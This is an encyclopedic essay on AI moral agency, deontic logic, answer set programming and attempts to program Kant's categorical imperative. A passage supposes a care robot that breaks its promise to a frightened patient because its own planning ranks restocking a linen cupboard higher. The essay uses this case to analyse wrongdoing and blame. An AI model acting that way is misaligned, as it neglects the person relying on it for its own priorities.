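# Whether AI systems can be moral agents: formal reasoning about duty and the capacity for ethical deliberation

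## What is being asked when we ask whether an AI system is a moral agent?

A moral agent is a being whose conduct can be right or wrong. On stronger accounts, others can also hold it responsible for what it does. Healthy adult humans are the standard example. Storms, rocks and toasters are not moral agents, even when they cause harm. Philosophers have long argued about cases in between, such as young children, people with psychopathy, some animals and corporations, and more recently about AI systems. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to get machines to act on moral considerations, use the phrase "artificial moral agent" for a machine that takes such considerations into account when it acts. The phrase leaves open whether the machine is a moral agent in the way an adult human is.

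The philosopher Jen Semler, in an abstract for a University of Oxford *DPhil Seminar* (2023), observed that people who oppose autonomous weapons, ethics programs in self-driving cars and computer judges often argue that AI systems are not moral agents. It is not always clear that they mean the same thing by this. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler counts eight meanings that philosophers have given the term. Some mean a being that has moral obligations, some a being that others can praise or blame, and some a being that handles moral matters competently or governs itself. A system could fit one of these definitions without fitting another. For example, a program might distribute relief supplies after a flood more fairly than any official and still have no moral obligations.

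### Agents and patients

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both moral agents and moral patients. A newborn is only a patient, because anyone who neglects her wrongs her, but nothing she does can be wrong. Philosophers who ask whether animals or rivers matter for their own sake, or whether an AI system has rights, are asking about moral patients.

How far the two groups overlap is less settled than it looks. Semler uses a list of five possibilities that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, two philosophers of information, drew up in 2004: no being is both agent and patient, some beings are both and others only one or the other, every patient is an agent, every agent is a patient, or the two groups are identical. Most philosophers seem to think that every agent is a patient. Familiar cases support them, since many beings are patients without being agents, but no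 one can point to an agent that cannot be wronged.

All the moral agents we know of are also moral patients, but Semler sees no obvious reason why this must be so. Someone could argue that only sentient beings can be agents and that all sentient beings are patients. The claim about agents would need its own defence, since philosophers dispute whether agency requires consciousness, and Semler denies that it does. If she is right, a machine could turn out to be the first known moral agent that cannot itself be wronged. Equally, proof that a machine suffers would not make it a moral agent, since dogs feel pain and are not moral agents.

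### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the Dartmouth College philosopher James Moor, gives a widely used classification of the senses in which a machine could count as ethical, from weakest to strongest.

- An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose operation has good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. One of Moor's examples is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
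- An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designers have built a moral concern into its workings, usually safety or security. A cash machine pays out the right amount, checks that the funds are there and often caps what a customer can withdraw in a day. Moor describes such behaviour as a designed reflex.
- An *explicit ethical agent* works with ethical information directly. It applies general principles to many kinds of situation and finds a reasonable way through when the principles conflict. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act, are Moor's example.
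- A *full ethical agent* also makes ethical judgements across many situations, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity for thoughts that are about something. The example is a normal adult human.

Moor thought Asimov's laws were poor ethics, because a robot that took seriously the ban on letting humans come to harm might have to roam the world preventing accidents. He thought engineers should try to build explicit ethical agents rather than full ones, because explicit agents were sophisticated enough to be interesting but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. In 2009 they were still science fiction. Today's chatbots at least appear to be explicit ethical agents, since they can lay out the considerations on each side of a dilemma and defend a verdict. Moor proposed to judge a robot's competence in much this way, by asking it to justify its decisions and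 comparing its justifications with those of good human decision-makers.

In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, which presents an earlier version of the scheme, Moor (2007) allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. As a cash machine is given more rules about withdrawals, and further rules for when those rules clash, it eventually becomes hard to say that it only reacts automatically.

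A more basic complaint is that the weaker kinds are not agents at all, as Wandmacher (2016) argues in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*. This seems right about the watch. Semler makes a similar point with a patch of ice on a pavement. If a pedestrian slips on it and hurts her back, that is bad, but the ice has done nothing wrong because it has not acted.

The four labels are still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether they still suit regulation under the European Union's AI Act. They are more useful for describing how moral considerations get into a machine than for deciding whether the machine is a moral agent. Semler notes that only full ethical agents seem to be moral agents in the philosopher's sense. Moor distinguishes these agents by three large and disputed properties, but he does not argue that each is necessary. He doubts that a machine needs consciousness or free will to make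 ethical decisions well, just as a chess program needs neither to play good chess.

### Doing wrong and deserving blame

The term "moral agent" can mean a being whose acts can be right or wrong, or one that others can fairly blame for its acts. Semler calls a being a *deontic* moral agent if its acts can be morally wrong, and a *responsible* moral agent if it is also accountable for its wrongs. On her account, some deontic agents are not responsible for anything.

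A person with an ordinary excuse can act wrongly without being to blame. In one of Semler's examples, somebody coerces a man into stealing his coworker's dog. Taking the dog is still wrong, but it would be reasonable not to hold him responsible. He is normally a responsible agent, and the coercion excuses him this once. Semler argues that some beings can act wrongly but are never responsible for it. Lennie, the cognitively impaired man in Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, kills animals and eventually a person without meaning to, and knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. A psychopath may be able to say which acts are wrong but not see their wrongness as a reason to hold back. Semler grants that the evidence on how psychopaths actually reason is thin and conflicting, so this example depends on that description of them.

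She thinks a being can do wrong only if it has moral concepts and can act, meaning that it does things because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. A lion acts when it kills a gazelle, but it has no concept of wrongness. A toddler who shares his toys only so that others will play with him complies with a moral norm but doesn't yet have a moral concept.

To be responsible and open to blame, an agent must also be responsive to moral reasons. This means it can notice a morally relevant fact, treat it as counting for or against an act, and change course because of it. The agent also needs some understanding of why an act matters and how moral reasons bear on one another.

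Suppose a care home patient who is afraid of the dark asks a robot at eight in the evening to come back at ten, and the robot promises that it will. At ten it is restocking a linen cupboard, and it carries on because its own planning ranks that task above returning to the patient. Nobody has told it to keep restocking.

If the promise was only soothing words triggered by the patient's request, the robot has malfunctioned. People might say it did "the wrong thing", but only in the sense that a printer does when it jams. But suppose the robot has states that can properly be called beliefs and intentions, and that it has the concept of a promise. It can tell a promise from a forecast, and it classes broken promises, including its own, as wrong. On Semler's account, its failure to return then wrongs the patient.

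Even if the robot acted wrongly, it may not be fair to blame it. Perhaps it doesn't treat the patient's fear as a reason to go. Perhaps it classifies promise-breaking as wrong without understanding why keeping a promise should matter more than tidying a cupboard. If so, it is in roughly the psychopath's position, capable of wrong but not accountable for it. The care home can have it repaired or reprogrammed, as Moor recommends for robots that are not full ethical agents. He calls this holding the robot causally responsible, but we can also hold a leaking pipe causally responsible without resenting it.

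These conclusions depend on the suppositions above. Semler argues that existing AI systems have no mental states and so do not act in the required sense, which would put any care robot now on the market below both standards. Other philosophers would not separate the two standards. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, builds responsibility into the definition, on the ground that moral agency as people usually ascribe it includes the capacity to be responsible. On that usage, the robot that breaks its promise is not a moral agent. The disagreement is partly about how to use the term and partly about whether an act can be wrongful if its doer was never a candidate for blame.

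A sceptic could say that children and Lennie are just less responsible, so there is no separate category for the robot. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees but being open to moral evaluation does not. She argues that although an act can be partly wrong, whoever does it either is or isn't the sort of thing that can do wrong. This reply is not decisive, because having moral concepts is surely a matter of degree, and she admits that the boundary is vague.

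Her case is stronger against the suggestion that people call a child's act wrong only to teach the child. People also call acts wrong when they are done by children they will never meet, or by adults whom no lesson will change.

### The Kantian vocabulary

Much of the argument about machines and duty draws on Immanuel Kant, who based morality on reason alone and proposed a test that looks at first like a check for consistency. His *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) introduces the terms that both sides use.

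A *maxim* is the principle on which a person acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, a maxim specifies a kind of act, the circumstances in which the person will do it, and the end she means to achieve by it. A nurse in a hurry might act on the maxim "When a patient is upset, I will promise to come back, though I do not mean to, in order to get away quickly." This maxim is subjective in Kant's sense, meaning it states what the nurse wills and leaves open whether anyone ought to will it.

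An imperative tells someone what they ought to do. Most imperatives are hypothetical, meaning they bind a person only given some end the person has willed, such as "do not lie, if you want to keep your good name." A *categorical imperative* binds without any such condition. Kant holds that there is fundamentally only one, and his first formula for it is to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. His best-known example is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will not keep. If everyone in financial difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, and nobody could get a loan by making one. The hurried nurse's maxim fails in the same way.

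Kant asks for more than passing the test. An act can be *in accordance with duty* without being done *from duty*. His example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price because it is good for business. The customers get honest service, but the act has no moral worth because the shopkeeper's motive is self-serving.

Velleman, a philosopher who has written on the *Groundwork*, retells the story with two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One wants to attract more customers. The other would rather shortchange people and refrains only because it is forbidden. Customers could not tell the two apart from the change they receive, but the two would act differently if honesty stopped being profitable. This is why Kant calls mere conformity to the moral law "contingent and precarious".

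Moor's cash machine gives honest change, as Kant's shopkeeper does. It has no concern for reputation, so it does not resemble the self-interested shopkeeper, but it hardly resembles the dutiful one either. Moor borrows Kant's contrast when he describes explicit ethical agents as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics", but he seems to mean something weaker. He requires only that the machine reach its decision by processing ethical principles, whereas Kant requires that the person be moved by respect for the law itself. Kant had already recognised the difficulty of inferring motives from behaviour in humans. He held that nobody can establish this motive with certainty from any example, because a hidden fear of disgrace may always have played a part.

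For Kant, *autonomy* is the will's property of being "a law to itself". Its opposite, *heteronomy*, is the condition of a will that takes its law from something outside its own reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an autonomous person to a free state, whose citizens live under laws that are in some sense their own, unlike a colony, which lives under laws imposed by another people. A person is autonomous when the principles that bind her get their authority from her own rational will.

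Heteronomous action includes obeying a king or God, but also acting on one's own desires, because the object a person wants then determines what she does. In *Autonomy, ethical* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), Andrews Reath writes that autonomy presupposes the capacity to critically assess any reason someone offers for an action and the capacity to be moved to act by reasons that do not depend on one's present desires and values.

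Engineers generally use "autonomy" in a different sense from Kant. They call a vehicle autonomous if it drives without human direction, and a better name for that is *independence*. The robot in the care home is independent all night, but the hours it spends without an operator are no evidence that it has or lacks autonomy in Kant's sense.

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), by John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, argues that unethical conduct rests on incoherent reasons and that behaviour without coherent reasons is not really action, so a genuinely autonomous machine would be ethical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different reading of Kant, on which present AI systems cannot act morally or immorally, have no duties and cannot be responsible for anything. On that reading, the care robot would fail even the lower of Semler's two standards.

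One side of the dispute holds that the right formal reasoning about duty is enough to make a machine a moral agent. The other holds that moral deliberation needs something this reasoning lacks, whether that is a will, the judgement to see what matters in a particular case, or reasons that are the machine's own.

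## How does a machine reason about obligation?

The most direct way to make a computer reason about duty is to write duties as formulas and have it draw conclusions from them by fixed rules. The formulas come from deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), philosophers in the Islamic world had noticed by the tenth century that these notions behave much like necessity, possibility and impossibility. The philosopher G. H. von Wright made deontic logic a full branch of symbolic logic in 1951.

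### Standard deontic logic

Let p stand for any statement, such as "the robot returns at ten". The formula Op means that p is obligatory. Logicians usually take O as basic and define the other two notions from it, writing ¬ for "not":

- p is *permitted* when its opposite is not obligatory: Pp = ¬O¬p.
- p is *forbidden* when its opposite is obligatory: Fp = O¬p.

Logicians define when such formulas are true using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in our world happens there. A statement is obligatory if it holds in every acceptable world, permitted if it holds in at least one, and forbidden if it holds in none. Our own world need not be acceptable, since people sometimes break promises, so Op does not imply p.

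The best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds three principles to ordinary logic. The arrow in p → q means "if p then q", and logicians count the formula as true whenever p is false.

- If p → q is obligatory and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq).
- Obligations do not conflict: Op → ¬O¬p.
- If logic alone proves p, then Op.

The no-conflict principle reflects the assumption that at least one acceptable world always exists. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to be true in that world, which is impossible. Logicians mostly treat the third principle, which looks odd, as a technical convenience.

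The care home robot promised to return to a frightened patient at ten. Let r be "the robot returns" and l be "the robot leaves the linen cupboard". Suppose the robot ought to return, and it ought to be the case that if the robot returns, it leaves the cupboard.

1. Or (given)
2. O(r → l) (given)
3. O(r → l) → (Or → Ol) (first principle)
4. Or → Ol (from 2 and 3)
5. Ol (from 1 and 4)
6. Ol → ¬O¬l (no conflicts)
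7. ¬O¬l (from 5 and 6)

Line 7 is the definition of Pl, so the robot is permitted to leave the cupboard. Each step depends only on the shape of the formulas. A program can therefore find and check the proof without any information about what r and l stand for.

### A letter, a neighbour and a fence

Logicians use puzzle cases to test formal systems for reasoning about obligation. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes these cases as sanity checks. Standard deontic logic fails several of them.

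Alf Ross published the best-known early case in 1941. Suppose you ought to mail a letter, so Om. It is true by logic alone that if you mail it, you mail it or burn it. By the third principle, this conditional is obligatory, so by the first principle you ought to mail the letter or burn it. You could fulfil this second duty by burning the letter. The same argument shows that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory, a rule logicians call inheritance.

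Some logicians think it is harmless to conclude that someone who must mail a letter must "mail it or burn it". They say this sounds wrong only because nobody who knew the letter had to be mailed would mention just the weaker duty. Others reject inheritance, the rule that produces the conclusion. The first view is reasonable for a robot that checks its acts against all its duties, since the duty to mail the letter is still among them. It is less reassuring if one program derives "mail it or burn it" and passes only that to another program as a task, because the second program could complete the task by burning the letter.

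Roderick Chisholm's puzzle, from 1963, does more damage. Jones's neighbours need help.

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help them: Og.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O¬t.
4. He does not go: ¬g.

All four could easily be true, and none seems to follow from the others. But by the first principle, sentence 2 implies Og → Ot, which together with sentence 1 implies Ot. Sentences 3 and 4 imply O¬t. So Jones ought to tell them and ought not to tell them, which contradicts the no-conflict principle.

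Sentence 2 has the "ought" outside the conditional and sentence 3 has it inside, but rewriting them to match does not help much. Changing sentence 3 to O(¬g → ¬t) removes the contradiction, but the new formula follows from sentence 1 by inheritance, because g logically implies that if not g, then anything at all. Changing sentence 2 to g → Ot makes it follow from sentence 4, since a conditional with a false first part counts as true. Either way, a real piece of moral advice becomes a trivial consequence of another sentence.

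The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* restates the puzzle using a promise to help a friend on Friday. If you break the promise, you ought to apologise on Saturday. But the standard system also proves that you ought to keep your promise *and* apologise for not keeping it. Even a logician who accepts conflicting duties would not want that result.

In a third case, one rule forbids fences and a second requires any fence that does exist to be white. Once someone has put up a fence, the second rule makes a white fence obligatory. A white fence is a fence, so by inheritance a fence is obligatory, although the first rule forbids it.

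These cases matter for machines because much of practical ethics concerns what to do after someone has failed in a duty, including rules about apologies, repairs, compensation and damage control.

### Obligation given a condition

Nearly all logicians now accept that the standard system cannot express a duty like the one in Chisholm's third sentence. A common repair is to add a two-place operator, O(q | p), which means "q is obligatory given p". This operator is basic, not defined in terms of the plain O and the arrow.

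In 1969 Bengt Hansson defined conditional obligation in terms of better and worse possible worlds. O(q | p), meaning that q is obligatory given p, holds if q is true in all the best of the worlds where p is true. A plain obligation, Oq, holds if q is true in all the best worlds overall.

In the best worlds overall, Jones goes to help his neighbours and tells them he is coming. Among the worlds where he stays at home, the best are those where he doesn't tell them he is coming, since they are not left waiting for him. So four statements can all be true together, and none follows from the rest: he ought to go (Og), he ought to tell them if he goes (O(t | g)), he ought not to tell them if he doesn't go (O(¬t | ¬g)), and he doesn't go (¬g).

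This removes the contradiction but does not settle what Jones should do. On Hansson's account, he still ought to tell them he is coming, because that is what happens in the best worlds, even though he is going to stay at home. Some logicians prefer *factual detachment*, in which a conditional duty applies when its condition is true, so p and O(q | p) together give Oq. The rival rule, *deontic detachment*, derives Oq from O(q | p) and Op, so p must be obligatory but need not be true. A system with both rules and no restrictions brings back the paradox, because it makes Jones obliged to tell them and obliged not to.

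James Forrester's 1984 example shows why factual detachment needs limits. Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently, and that he is in fact going to kill her. Unrestricted factual detachment gives him a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still not kill her at all. A popular compromise allows the inference only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can still change it. While Jones has time to set out to help his neighbours, he ought to go and tell them he is coming. Once it is too late to go, he ought not to tell them that. A robot using this rule would need to track time and what it could still prevent, and standard deontic logic can't represent either.

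### Conflicting duties

Duties can also conflict when nobody has done anything wrong. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright discusses a case in which one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids stopping in front of military bases. The two laws conflict when a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright uses this case to argue that a logic for law must allow for conflicts.

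Deleting the no-conflict principle is not enough. If Op and O¬p are both true, the remaining principles make the contradiction "p and not p" obligatory. A contradiction implies every statement, so by inheritance every statement is obligatory, including that the driver at the base ram the gate. Logicians call this *deontic explosion* and are still studying how it arises in logics for duties that apply when another duty has been broken, as in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026).

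Non-monotonic logics avoid the explosion by letting new information cancel old conclusions. If you know only that Chilly is a bird, you can conclude that Chilly flies. If you then learn that Chilly is a penguin, you withdraw that conclusion. In ordinary logic you could not withdraw it, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more.

Answer set programming is a way to write rules of this kind so that a computer can run them. The programmer supplies facts and rules, and a program called a solver finds the *answer sets*, which are consistent sets of conclusions in which a fact or rule supports every member. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* that the language has two kinds of "not". Default negation holds when the program fails to prove a statement, while strong negation holds only when the program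 proves the statement false. If a hospital robot finds no allergy in a patient's file, it can conclude "not allergic" by default negation, but strong negation would require evidence such as a negative test.

Wright applies the method to a case in which a minor has intentionally killed someone. One statute requires punishment for killers and another forbids punishing minors. The program contains two facts and two rules:

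- The defendant is a killer.
- The defendant is a minor.
- Punish a killer, unless the program has proved that she should not be punished.
- Do not punish a minor, unless the program has proved that she should be punished.

Assuming that the defendant should be punished blocks the rule about minors, and the rule about killers then supports the assumption. The opposite assumption is supported in the same way. The program therefore has two answer sets, one with punishment and one without, rather than a contradiction from which every statement follows.

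A program still needs a way to get from two answer sets to one decision. *Sceptical* reasoning accepts only what all the answer sets have in common. Here they share only that the defendant is a killer and a minor, which doesn't give a court a ruling. Wright prefers *credulous* reasoning, which settles on exactly one answer set, and adds a constraint that discards any set without a ruling.

The reason comes from Kant, who wrote that a collision of duties is "not even conceivable". Wright thinks this is false of actual statute books and reads it as a demand on lawmakers: when laws conflict, a legitimate public authority must decide which one gives way, and the decision must be precise enough to enforce. A second program shows how this might work. It contains a law against murder and a law that permits force in self-defence. For an intentional shooting by someone under attack, it produces two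 answer sets, which exposes the conflict. Wright resolves it by adding the exception that criminal law has long recognised, which leaves one answer set, in which the shooting is permitted.

Gupta and colleagues instead treat an obligation as a constraint. If p is obligatory, the solver rejects every candidate world in which it cannot prove p. They report that this resolves the old paradoxes. The approach requires care about which world a condition refers to, because the constraints describe worlds where people do their duty, while a broken promise is a fact about the actual world. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* uses constraints that a solution can break for a penalty, which suits cases where one duty should override another.

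Another difficulty is distinguishing a duty that has been overridden from one that has been violated. If you miss a lunch appointment because you are rushing your choking child to hospital, your duty to the child overrides the appointment, but if you miss it because you can't be bothered to go, you have violated your duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a non-monotonic treatment of the promise puzzle, in which new information can remove earlier conclusions, can blur this difference. In Daniel Bonevac's version, breaking the promise creates a duty to apologise, and the duty *not* to apologise, which you would have had if you had kept your word, drops out. The objection is that you have violated that duty too, and nothing has cancelled it. This seems a serious problem for a robot that is supposed to make amends, because it needs a record of which duties it broke and which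 were rightly overridden.

### Proving that an act is permitted

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed using deontic logics to control robots. Under its rule, a robot should perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic", and should perform every relevant action that is obligatory for it, allowing for ties and conflicts.

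Human overseers first choose an ethical code for the robot, which could be utilitarian, Kantian, religious or a mixture. Engineers translate the code into formulas and add general truths about time, events and actions, along with particular facts such as a hospital's floor plan. Before each meaningful act, the robot must have a proof from these formulas and facts that the act is at least permitted. If the software cannot determine whether it is, the robot stops and consults its overseers.

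Bringsjord and his colleagues wanted proofs because they thought testing was too weak a basis for trusting a robot, which may behave well in a thousand trials and badly in the next. They also thought machines could not work directly with ordinary language, so nobody could give a robot Asimov's laws in English. This second reason is much weaker now that language models can easily read rules in English. The first still holds, because a model's ability to explain a rule does not prove that the model will follow it.

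Their example uses John Horty's logic, which distinguishes what ought to happen from what an agent ought to do. Suppose a man with five dollars can keep it or gamble it, and if he gambles he will either win five more or lose it all. The best outcome is that he gambles and wins, so in the standard system it ought to be that he gambles. But it does not follow that he ought to gamble, because he might lose.

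The example takes place in an intensive care unit in 2020, which was then the future. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover, and robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain. R1 could switch off the life support so that five other people get organs. R2 could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. There are four candidate codes:

- Under J, R1 ought to end the life support.
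- Under J*, R1 ought to end the life support and R2 ought to delay the painkiller.
- Under O, R2 ought not to delay the painkiller.
- Under O*, R2 ought not to delay the painkiller and R1 ought not to end the life support.

The best outcome is that the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the drug on time. The software checks whether each code guarantees this outcome, and only O* does. Code O fails because it leaves R1 free to act either way. The result also depends on assuming that the robots carry out their most stringent obligations, so the proof covers their conduct only if the machinery works as designed.

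Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged limits to their method. They recast Chisholm's puzzle with a surgeon who fails to perform a lifesaving operation, derived the contradiction, and conceded that their method did not yet cover situations in which someone had already violated a duty. Even a robot that never erred would meet such situations, because the humans it works with will sometimes fail in their duties. Proof search could also be slow, although they thought a given setting would need no more than about four million formulas, which the theorem provers of the day could handle. The method is also useless in settings for which humans cannot state an ethical code, and they recommended keeping robots out of life-or-death work there.

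Later work in the same line uses richer logics. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* describes a stack of reasoning systems whose top layer adds a logic of conditionals. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* addresses the principle that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing it as a means would be wrong. Researchers have also applied the logic it uses to false beliefs and to giving in to temptation. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider an artificial agent that must solve an ethical problem after receiving inconsistent reports from other agents.

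The 2006 paper calls the two hospital robots ethical agents once, in passing. But Florence Simon (2020) reports in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* that Bringsjord denied that robots like these are moral agents in his paper "Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us". A robot in his laboratory called PERI could hold or drop a ball that represented the Earth, depending on its programming and the people who controlled it. Bringsjord also considered a version that acted on whatever a theorem prover showed to be advisable. Humans had built the prover, so in his view this version had no free will either. Adding a random element would make the robot less predictable but would not give it free will.

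John Sullins, who thinks some robots could be moral agents, replied that culture and education shape human beliefs and goals in much the same way, so if Bringsjord's argument worked, humans would not be moral agents either. Simon defends Bringsjord by arguing that nobody picks a child's genes, whereas programmers determine everything a robot can do. This defence is weak. Even if parents chose their daughter's genes, she would surely still be responsible for what she did as an adult. The claim about programmers also fits a hand-written prover much better than a system that learns from data. Sullins's reply shows that having a maker is not enough to rule out moral agency, but it does not show that PERI has whatever makes humans moral agents.

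### What a proof establishes

A proof that an act is permitted shows only that the verdict follows from the norms and facts someone supplied. If the hospital installed code J instead of O*, the same software would prove that R1 ought to switch off the life support. The proof would be valid, and the fault would lie in the code or perhaps in the list of facts, since somebody also has to decide which features of the case to include.

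Philosophers of law distinguish two uses of a sentence like "You may park here for one hour." A traffic authority can use it to grant permission. A passer-by can use it to report a permission that already exists, and only then is it clearly true or false. The theorem prover's output is like the passer-by's sentence. It is a report of what the hospital's code allows, and the authority behind that code belongs to the people who chose it.

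Bringsjord's programme deliberately keeps humans in charge of the norms. In the hospital example, the software makes part of the choice of norms itself. It works out that O* is the code to adopt by looking for the code that guarantees the best outcome, but humans had already ranked the outcomes. A machine that chose its own ranking would need a further standard to choose it by.

Deontic logic cannot supply that standard alone. Without norms as premises, standard deontic logic can prove only trivial obligations, such as that it ought to either rain or not rain. Checking for consistency is not enough either. A solver can find that two statutes clash, as Wright's does, but J* and O* are both consistent, and one of them requires a robot to kill a patient. Kant's universal-law test appears to avoid this problem, because it is meant to reject some maxims by their form, without starting from a list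 of duties.

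## Can Kant's universal-law test be written as a program?

Kant's first formula reads almost like instructions for a computer: take a maxim, imagine that everyone acts on it, and reject it if a contradiction follows. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) proposed using it in machine ethics. He argued that a rule-based theory produces rules for action, and computers are good at handling rules. In the 2011 reprint, he asks only for "a simulacrum of ethical deliberation" from the machine and adds that a great many humans may do no better.

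Powers considered three views of how the formula works, each of which would need a different kind of program.

- On the *mere consistency* view, the machine deduces what to do directly from facts.
- On the *commonsense practical reasoning* view, it uses non-monotonic logic, which can withdraw conclusions.
- On the *coherency* view, deliberation resembles belief revision, the process of adjusting a body of beliefs when a new one does not fit. Presumably the machine would check a new maxim against those it already accepts.

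A test for mere consistency is the easiest version to program, but *Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that it may be empty, because it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. "I will make a false promise to get money" contains no contradiction by itself. Programmers could add subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules to get more verdicts, but it would then matter how much of each verdict came from these additions rather than from Kant's test.

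### Starting with the second formula

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) observed that Powers had supplied neither a detailed formalization nor a program. They regarded the first formula as an open problem and worked instead on the second, which is never to treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end.

Their program receives a list of possible actions, the consequences and goal of each, and a table of whom each action or consequence helps or harms. An action treats a person as an *end* if some goal of the action benefits her and none harms her. On the narrower of two definitions, an action treats her as a *means* if it affects her through something that helps bring about the goal. On the wider definition, it does so if any of its direct consequences affects her. The action is permitted if everyone it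 treats as a means is also treated as an end.

Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy when she sees how thrilled Alice is. Nobody is worse off, but the program forbids the gift because Bob is using Alice's happiness only as a means to Celia's. If Alice's happiness is also one of his goals, the gift is permitted. The program also forbids Bob from borrowing a hundred dollars from Alice intending never to pay it back.

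The method has more trouble with duties to do good. If Bob walks past Alice while she is drowning, he isn't using her, so the program permits him to walk past. Lindner and Bentzen therefore added a principle that an agent should choose, among permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. They still could not capture Kant's duty to develop one's talents, because Bob can benefit from both laziness and hard work.

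This program works, but a person has to specify who is affected, whether the effect is good or bad, and what the agent's goals are. In the flowers case, adding one goal reverses the verdict. The first formula appeals more to programmers because it seems to need less of this information.

### What counts as a contradiction?

To program the universal-law test, someone must first decide what counts as a contradiction. John Stuart Mill complained that Kant never found a contradiction in universal wrongdoing, only consequences that nobody would choose. *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Korsgaard, 1985) distinguishes three readings of "contradiction".

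On the *logical* reading, the act becomes inconceivable once everyone does it. If everyone who needed money falsely promised to repay it, the practice of promising would die out. We would then have to imagine people making promises in a world where promises don't exist.

This reading has trouble with wrongs that do not depend on a practice. Korsgaard imagines a mother who kills children that cry at night more than average, so that she can sleep. Every mother could conceivably do this, since killing depends only on the laws of nature and cannot fall out of use as promising can. Korsgaard calls acts like promising conventional and acts like killing natural.

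On the *teleological* reading, the maxim conflicts with a natural purpose or with a harmony of human purposes. For instance, promising might have the purpose of creating trust, and universal false promising would defeat that purpose. But the man who wants the loan may not care about trust in general. Unless something commits him to that purpose, he can accept its defeat without contradicting himself.

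On the *practical* reading, which Korsgaard defends, the act would no longer achieve the agent's own purpose. The man's false promise would not get him a loan, and he can't dismiss this, because the purpose in his maxim is to get the money.

Korsgaard's main argument for this reading comes from Kant's account of means and ends. To will an end, rather than wishing for it, is to see yourself as the cause that will bring it about, and so to will the necessary means. The man relies on a false promise as a means of getting cash. By willing that everyone do the same, he wills a world where false promises no longer get anyone cash.

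This also answers an objection from Hegel, who thought the test was empty because a world without property or deposits involves no contradiction. Korsgaard agrees that such a world is possible. The contradiction arises only for someone who plans to exploit the system of deposits while willing a law that would destroy it.

The practical reading can also handle some natural acts, such as murdering a rival to get a job. If everyone did this, whoever got the job could be murdered for it in turn. Korsgaard argues that wanting a job includes wanting to be secure in it, so everyone's using this method would defeat the murderer's purpose. She concedes that killing for revenge is harder to handle, since the killer wants an immediate result and universal killing would not prevent it.

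The two attempts below to formalize the first formula adopt the practical reading, mainly because it can condemn natural acts without inventing purposes for nature. It also suits a program, which can more easily check whether an act still causes a result than whether a whole way of life is conceivable. Kant scholars still disagree about which reading is right. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, favours a reading in which the contradiction lies in willing a maxim as your own and as a universal law at the same time.

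### Singh's version in a theorem prover

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote the test for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can call on other software to search for them. The starting point was a deontic logic with an operator for conditional obligation. Singh added Kant's test as an axiom, using about a hundred lines of code, with these definitions:

- A *maxim* is a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G.
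- A person s *wills* the maxim if s does A whenever C holds: C → A(s).
- The maxim is *effective* for s if G comes about when s wills it and not otherwise.
- The maxim is *not universalizable* if, when everyone wills it, it is not effective.
- A *well-formed* maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited.

Singh counts a maxim as well-formed if its circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast" fails this condition. Singh added the condition after finding that the test was inconsistent without it, and presents this as an example of a computer helping philosophers notice something.

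The definition of willing ignores the goal G, even though G is part of the maxim. Kant's self-interested shopkeeper would therefore count as willing the maxim "when a customer buys something, charge the usual price in order to be fair", just because he always charges that price. Diekmann (2023), in *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, built another Isabelle version that deliberately judges only the outward results of acts, and warned readers that it probably conflicts with Kant.

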